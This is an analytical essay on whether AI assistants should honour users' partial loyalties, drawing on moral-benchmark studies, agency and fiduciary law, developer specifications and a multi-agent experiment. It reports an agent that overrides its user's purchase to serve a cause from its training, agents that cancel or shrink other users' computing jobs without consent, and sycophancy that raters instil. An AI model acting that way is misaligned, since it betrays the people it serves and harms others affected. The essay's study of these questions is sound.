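*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the nine-statement questionnaire on instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. A model's answers can change with the wording and order of the options, so the researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and ran each ten times, which gave 540 answers per model. The table shows the averages on the 1 to 7 scale, with a dash where a model's answers varied too much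 to show a consistent view.

| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Falcon 7B | 5.84 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | – |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Yi 34B | 4.63 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
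| *Lay people* | *3.65* | *3.31* |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Falcon 40B | – | – |

Ten models endorsed impartial beneficence significantly more than lay people did, and most were less willing to accept harm. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial" morality because it matches neither ordinary opinion nor any standard moral theory. They also had GPT-4 write more statements, kept 90 after three experts on utilitarianism reviewed them, and got similar results when they retested nine models.

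But the larger models were generally closer to lay people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus scored below them. All 15 models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The scale is also only a rough measure of impartiality. A model could strongly agree that people should give away money they don't need and still advise the payer to choose the child.

### Reporting a stranger or a brother

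*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests more directly how models treat personal ties. The researchers described someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crime was an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. Each prompt asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it". With several wordings of each case, there were 1,296 prompts, and the researchers gave each one three times to six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

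The models were asked what was right, what people do, and what they would do themselves. For all three questions, they favoured reporting more often when the crime was worse and less often when the culprit was closer to the witness, but closeness mattered much more for some questions than for others. Every model had a median reporting rate above 90% when asked what was right, and the models chose to report more than 90% of the time on average when asked what they would do themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and mentioned loyalty more in those answers. For instance, when the burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people wouldn't do it.

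This gap need not be an inconsistency, as the researchers call it, because someone can expect most people to shield a brother and still think they ought to report him. The last question is also ambiguous, because it describes the culprit as the witness's brother and then switches to "you". A model has no brother, so its answer may show only what it would do as a bystander. A defender of partiality could also accept these answers, since a person can think that family ties justify helping a brother at a stranger's expense but not hiding a violent crime he has committed.

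One result does suggest that the models undervalue loyalty by ordinary standards. Four annotators judged whether 80 of the cases *should* be reported, and their answers closely matched the models' predictions of what people *would* do, with rank correlations above 0.90. If a larger group answered the same way, many people would regard loyalty as right in cases where the models treat it as mere human weakness. Four annotators are too few to establish this, and all four agreed in only 61% of cases.

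The six models are also no longer the most capable. The researchers' comparison of versions of OLMo, an open model, suggests that later training can affect the gap between "should" and "would", so results for one generation may not carry over to the next.

### What to learn from partial judgments

Developers adjust models using examples of preferred answers and people's ratings, so a model can pick up its raters' loyalties. How much this matters depends on the kind of loyalty. Suppose ten parents have one child each, and each parent gives their own child a weight of 3 and every other child a weight of 1. Each child gets 3 from one parent and 1 from each of the other nine, so every child's total is 12 even though every parent was partial.

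An eleventh child with no parents would get a total of only 10. Group loyalty creates a worse problem. If eight of the ten adults belong to one religion and two to another, and everyone gives members of their own religion a weight of 1.5 and the others 1, each member of the majority gets 8 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 14, and each member of the minority gets 2 × 1.5 + 8 × 1 = 11. Nobody in the example thinks the larger religion matters more in itself, but a system that added up their judgments would treat it as if it did.

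A developer can avoid this by having the system learn partial judgments in their agent-relative form. The claim that a parent has reason to favour her own child is about parents, so it gives a system with no children no reason to favour any particular child. It also gives no extra weight to popular groups. A model that had learned the claim in this form could help a mother and still sort hospital patients by need.

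The debunkers' arguments are also strongest here. People feel loyalty to a group so easily, even on the basis of a supposed taste for Klee, that the feeling is weak evidence of how much anyone matters. An AI system can understand that its users have such loyalties without adopting them as its own values. Scale is another reason for caution. Askell and Carlsmith point out in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, that Claude talks to many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. Confirming their existing prejudices could have an outsized effect too.

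### Why a system might honour them

Discounting partial commitments also has risks. A developer who trained a model to ignore every conviction that evolution could explain would face Kahane's dilemma, because the model would also have to ignore the conviction that pain is bad. There is also much less evidence about considered beliefs than about feelings. Cosker-Rowland advised judging a belief by how the person reached it, but an assistant rarely knows this. A user may have thought about parental duty for years before typing a one-line request.

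Equally careful moral philosophers disagree about whether partiality needs an impartial justification. A company that trained its models to correct users' family loyalties would be settling that question for a very large number of people who hadn't asked it to.

Respect for autonomy gives AI systems a reason to honour partial commitments whether or not partiality is justified. People are entitled to make some decisions badly, including many decisions about their own money. The same reason applies to impartial users. If someone wants to give much of their income to strangers abroad, as Singer does, an assistant that kept urging them to save more for their children would be as intrusive as one that told a mother to think about other people's children.

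But autonomy gives an assistant a reason only to carry out the payer's decision, not to agree with it or conclude from it that the child matters more. It also supports honouring partial commitments only when the decision is the user's to make. The payer's right to spend their own money on treatment doesn't include a right to jump the queue for a transplant, because places on the list aren't theirs to allocate.

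### Serving someone without sharing their priorities

A lawyer can represent a father in a custody dispute without thinking that his interests matter more than the mother's, or even that he ought to win. The lawyer's partiality comes from the job, which is useful from an impartial point of view because people need representatives they can rely on. An AI assistant could serve its user in the same way. Kin selection would be irrelevant to whether it should, because the justification wouldn't depend on a feeling that the user is special.

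Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply the law of agency to AI shopping agents. Under that law, an agent owes a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person it represents. If you send a human agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and she finds them for $9,000, she can't charge you the full amount and keep the difference. Riedl and Desai also imagine an AI agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive one because the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause the agent's training favours. The user gets a phonograph within budget but pays extra to support a value they never chose.

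An agent would fail in the same way if the payer told it to pay for the child's treatment and it quietly paid for the stranger's instead, even if Singer is right about what the payer should have done. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to their principals except where this would break the law. This rule is clear, but it gives outsiders little protection where the law is weak. A human lawyer works in a system with a judge and usually an opposing lawyer, whereas much of what an assistant does for its user affects people whom nobody represents.

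Loyalty is also hard to specify. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and asks what unstated limits apply. "Do whatever is best for my daughter" raises the same problem, since few parents who say it mean that the agent may lie on a form. Kolt adds that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at enormous speed and scale.

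Another legal idea concerns the companies that build assistants. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers can owe their users fiduciary duties, the strict duties that trustees have to beneficiaries. Developers control how an assistant behaves, users can't check whether it serves their interests, and over months of use they come to rely on it. What turns this into a fiduciary relationship, according to Lange, is an undertaking. A company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for its user invites the user to rely on it, and so takes on four duties:

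- *Loyalty*: not putting its own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of the user's.
- *Care*: making informed decisions, which includes looking for harms that users can't see for themselves.
- *Good faith*: changing the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship.
- *Candour*: telling users about important facts and changes.

These are special obligations, and they don't depend on love or shared history. Even a voluntarist could accept them, since the company has chosen to invite its users' reliance. But developers owe these duties to users, and the duties don't settle whether an assistant should put its user's child ahead of a stranger's. Lange applies loyalty mainly to commercial conflicts of interest, such as designing an assistant to keep people talking because this is profitable, and leaves conflicts between users for later work.

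Lange's account bears on advice. Human raters tend to reward agreement, so training on their ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning it affirms whatever the user already thinks. A sycophantic assistant would tell a devoted mother that her child comes first and a nationalist that his country does. This might please them, but it wouldn't teach them anything about what they owe. An assistant can be loyal to a user and still give unwelcome advice, as a good lawyer does when telling clients that their case is weak.

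### What developers ask of their models

Askell and Carlsmith distinguish Claude's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from third parties, whose interests it should still consider. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and should not lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

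When users' wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to do whatever is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes. The phrase "most beneficial" and the comparison with a contractor could conflict, and the comparison seems the better guide to ordinary requests, given what Askell and Carlsmith say about autonomy and lecturing. Taken alone, the phrase might suggest Sidgwick's maxim, under which Claude would have to ask whether the stranger needs the payer's money more. A contractor's duty to outsiders is not to endanger them, so one who adds a room to a rich client's house doesn't ask whether a homeless family needs the bricks.

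Anthropic still asks Claude to do more than obey the law. Its list of values for Claude to weigh includes the equal and fair treatment of all individuals, and it wants Claude to take care with requests that are legal but moderately harmful to others.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, the document that sets out its rules, around five underlying values, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. These are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI describes the first as the foundation of its approach. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, so outsiders count too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in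 philosophy and practice.

OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, bears more directly on impartiality. It states that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. This resembles Hare's two levels of moral thinking, because the company asks what would be good for everyone and answers that models should mostly follow instructions within limits. A defender could add that models, like people, may miscalculate what is best for the world. A critic could reply that an instruction-following model does most for the people who have access to one.

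Models also don't always follow written rules. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking did so 87% of the time. These figures cover all kinds of behaviour, including tone, so they don't show how often either model handled requests involving partiality as the company intended.

### When everyone has their own agent

An agent's loyalty to its user may look different when every user has an agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. They used 77 scenarios and tested as many as five models in each setting: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the terra and sol versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs.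 In another, four programmers' agents competed to get fixes into a piece of software before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic, which had to move a routine patient to fit each one in.

The table shows the results for the two Claude models. For the first two settings, it lists the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, it lists the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the routine patient got a new one.

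| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents able to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent met one chosen user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests were generous, such as paying more than an equal share so that others could pay less.

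Many agents failed because they did too little for their own users, not because they were too loyal. As the number of teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, a pushier agent would have done better for the patients whose deadlines were missed. Sonnet 5 agents that missed a deadline had usually offered the patient something else, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care, while Opus 5 agents more often booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

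GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher overall. A researcher whose job was cancelled would still have a fair complaint, even if an impartial observer who looked only at the total score might welcome the interference.

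Shared rules repaired much of the damage. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than single agents had achieved without those instructions. In the software setting, both teams reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent dropped the least important correction. Goodin's division of labour also depends on such rules, because giving every swimmer a lifeguard works only if the lifeguards know which swimmer comes first when two need the same boat.

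### Choosing a child's school

Suppose a mother asks an AI assistant to find the best secondary school for her daughter. The assistant has no reason to hold back just because natural selection can easily explain why she cares more about this girl's education than about anyone else's. Somebody has to choose, the mother knows her daughter, and most impartial theories would leave the decision to her. The assistant should compare the schools by how well they would suit the daughter, and say so if the famous school her mother prefers looks like a bad fit. It would be useless to tell the mother that some other girl would gain more from the place.

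Suppose the school has 100 places and 101 applicants, so admitting the daughter means rejecting another child. An honest application is still fair, because the other parents can apply under the same rules. The assistant should refuse to help her mother give a false address, because that would unfairly take a place from a child whose parents told the truth. If the school uses the same model to sort applications, the model should give the daughter no advantage, even if it helped her mother apply.

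Lawful requests can also cause trouble when many people make them. If every parent's agent applied to forty schools and held each offer until the last day, other families would wait months for places that the families holding them didn't want. Riedl and Desai describe a similar problem in restaurants, where bots book tables and resell the reservations. If one mother's agent applied to fewer schools, the problem would remain and her daughter would lose out. The admissions office has to limit applications, and families with no agent would benefit most if it did.

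### Hiring a nephew

A manager at a large company asks an assistant to write a job advertisement that only his nephew will fit. The manager is fond of his nephew and may well owe him help, but the job isn't the manager's to give, because he is an agent acting for his employer, the principal. If he passes over a better candidate for his nephew, he uses his position for private benefit, much like the buyer who pockets the difference on the widgets. If the employer also supplied the assistant, the manager is asking it to work against the company that deployed it.

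Defenders of partiality can agree with debunkers here. An assistant that declined to rig the advertisement would apply a standard that most people already seem to accept for such roles, judging by McManus and colleagues' story about the professor.

The AI system could still help the nephew improve his CV and practise interview questions, and it could suggest that the manager declare the relationship and let a colleague make the decision. If the nephew then turned out to be the best candidate, he could have the job without anyone having grounds for complaint.

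The case is different if the manager owns the business and bears the losses from a poor choice. Many people think a baker may pass her shop on to a nephew, and an AI assistant could reasonably help her do it, as long as the law allows it. The assistant should still advise her against advertising the post and interviewing ten people for a job she has already promised him. Those applicants would give up their time because of a false impression, and she can favour her nephew without misleading anyone.

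### Giving only to fellow believers

A man asks an assistant to distribute £1,000 a month to people in need, but only to members of his own religion. The money is his, and nobody else has a right to a share of it. He isn't breaking a duty to an employer, as the manager is, but he also can't say that he knows the recipients' needs best, as the mother can. His request is therefore the hardest of the three for a debunker to accept and the easiest to defend by appealing to autonomy.

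An assistant can give a religious donor useful information without telling him how much his religion should count. Suppose that with £1,000, a charity run by his co-religionists can treat ten of them, while another charity can treat thirty people of any background. To prefer the first on benefit alone, he would have to give a fellow believer's treatment more than three times the weight of a stranger's. The assistant can give him both figures if he would probably want to know them, and leave the weighting to him. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, similarly says that models should help users make their own best decisions and give critical feedback, without steering them towards an agenda.

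If he asks whether he *ought* to restrict his giving, he has invited moral advice, and the assistant should give it honestly. It could explain that, on most accounts, sharing a religion at most permits him to favour distant believers, that his scriptures may also praise helping outsiders, and that the strength of his loyalty is weak evidence of a duty. Once he has decided, it should send the money where he says. Diverting even £50 to the more effective charity would repeat the mistake of the agent that bought the more expensive phonograph.

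He would have less freedom if the money came from other people. A relief fund that has asked the public to help "everyone affected by the flood" has promised to consider everyone, so an assistant that distributes its money should refuse a trustee's private instruction to skip families of another faith.

Autonomy also cannot be the whole defence of the religious donor's request, because it would apply equally to a donor who wanted to help only people of his own race. Under Riedl and Desai's rule, an assistant would have to ask only whether the second donor's request was lawful. Askell and Carlsmith's concern for equal and fair treatment gives a model a reason to refuse that request, but it also counts to some extent against the religious donor. The two donors could be equally sincere, so a developer can treat them differently only by judging the ties themselves.
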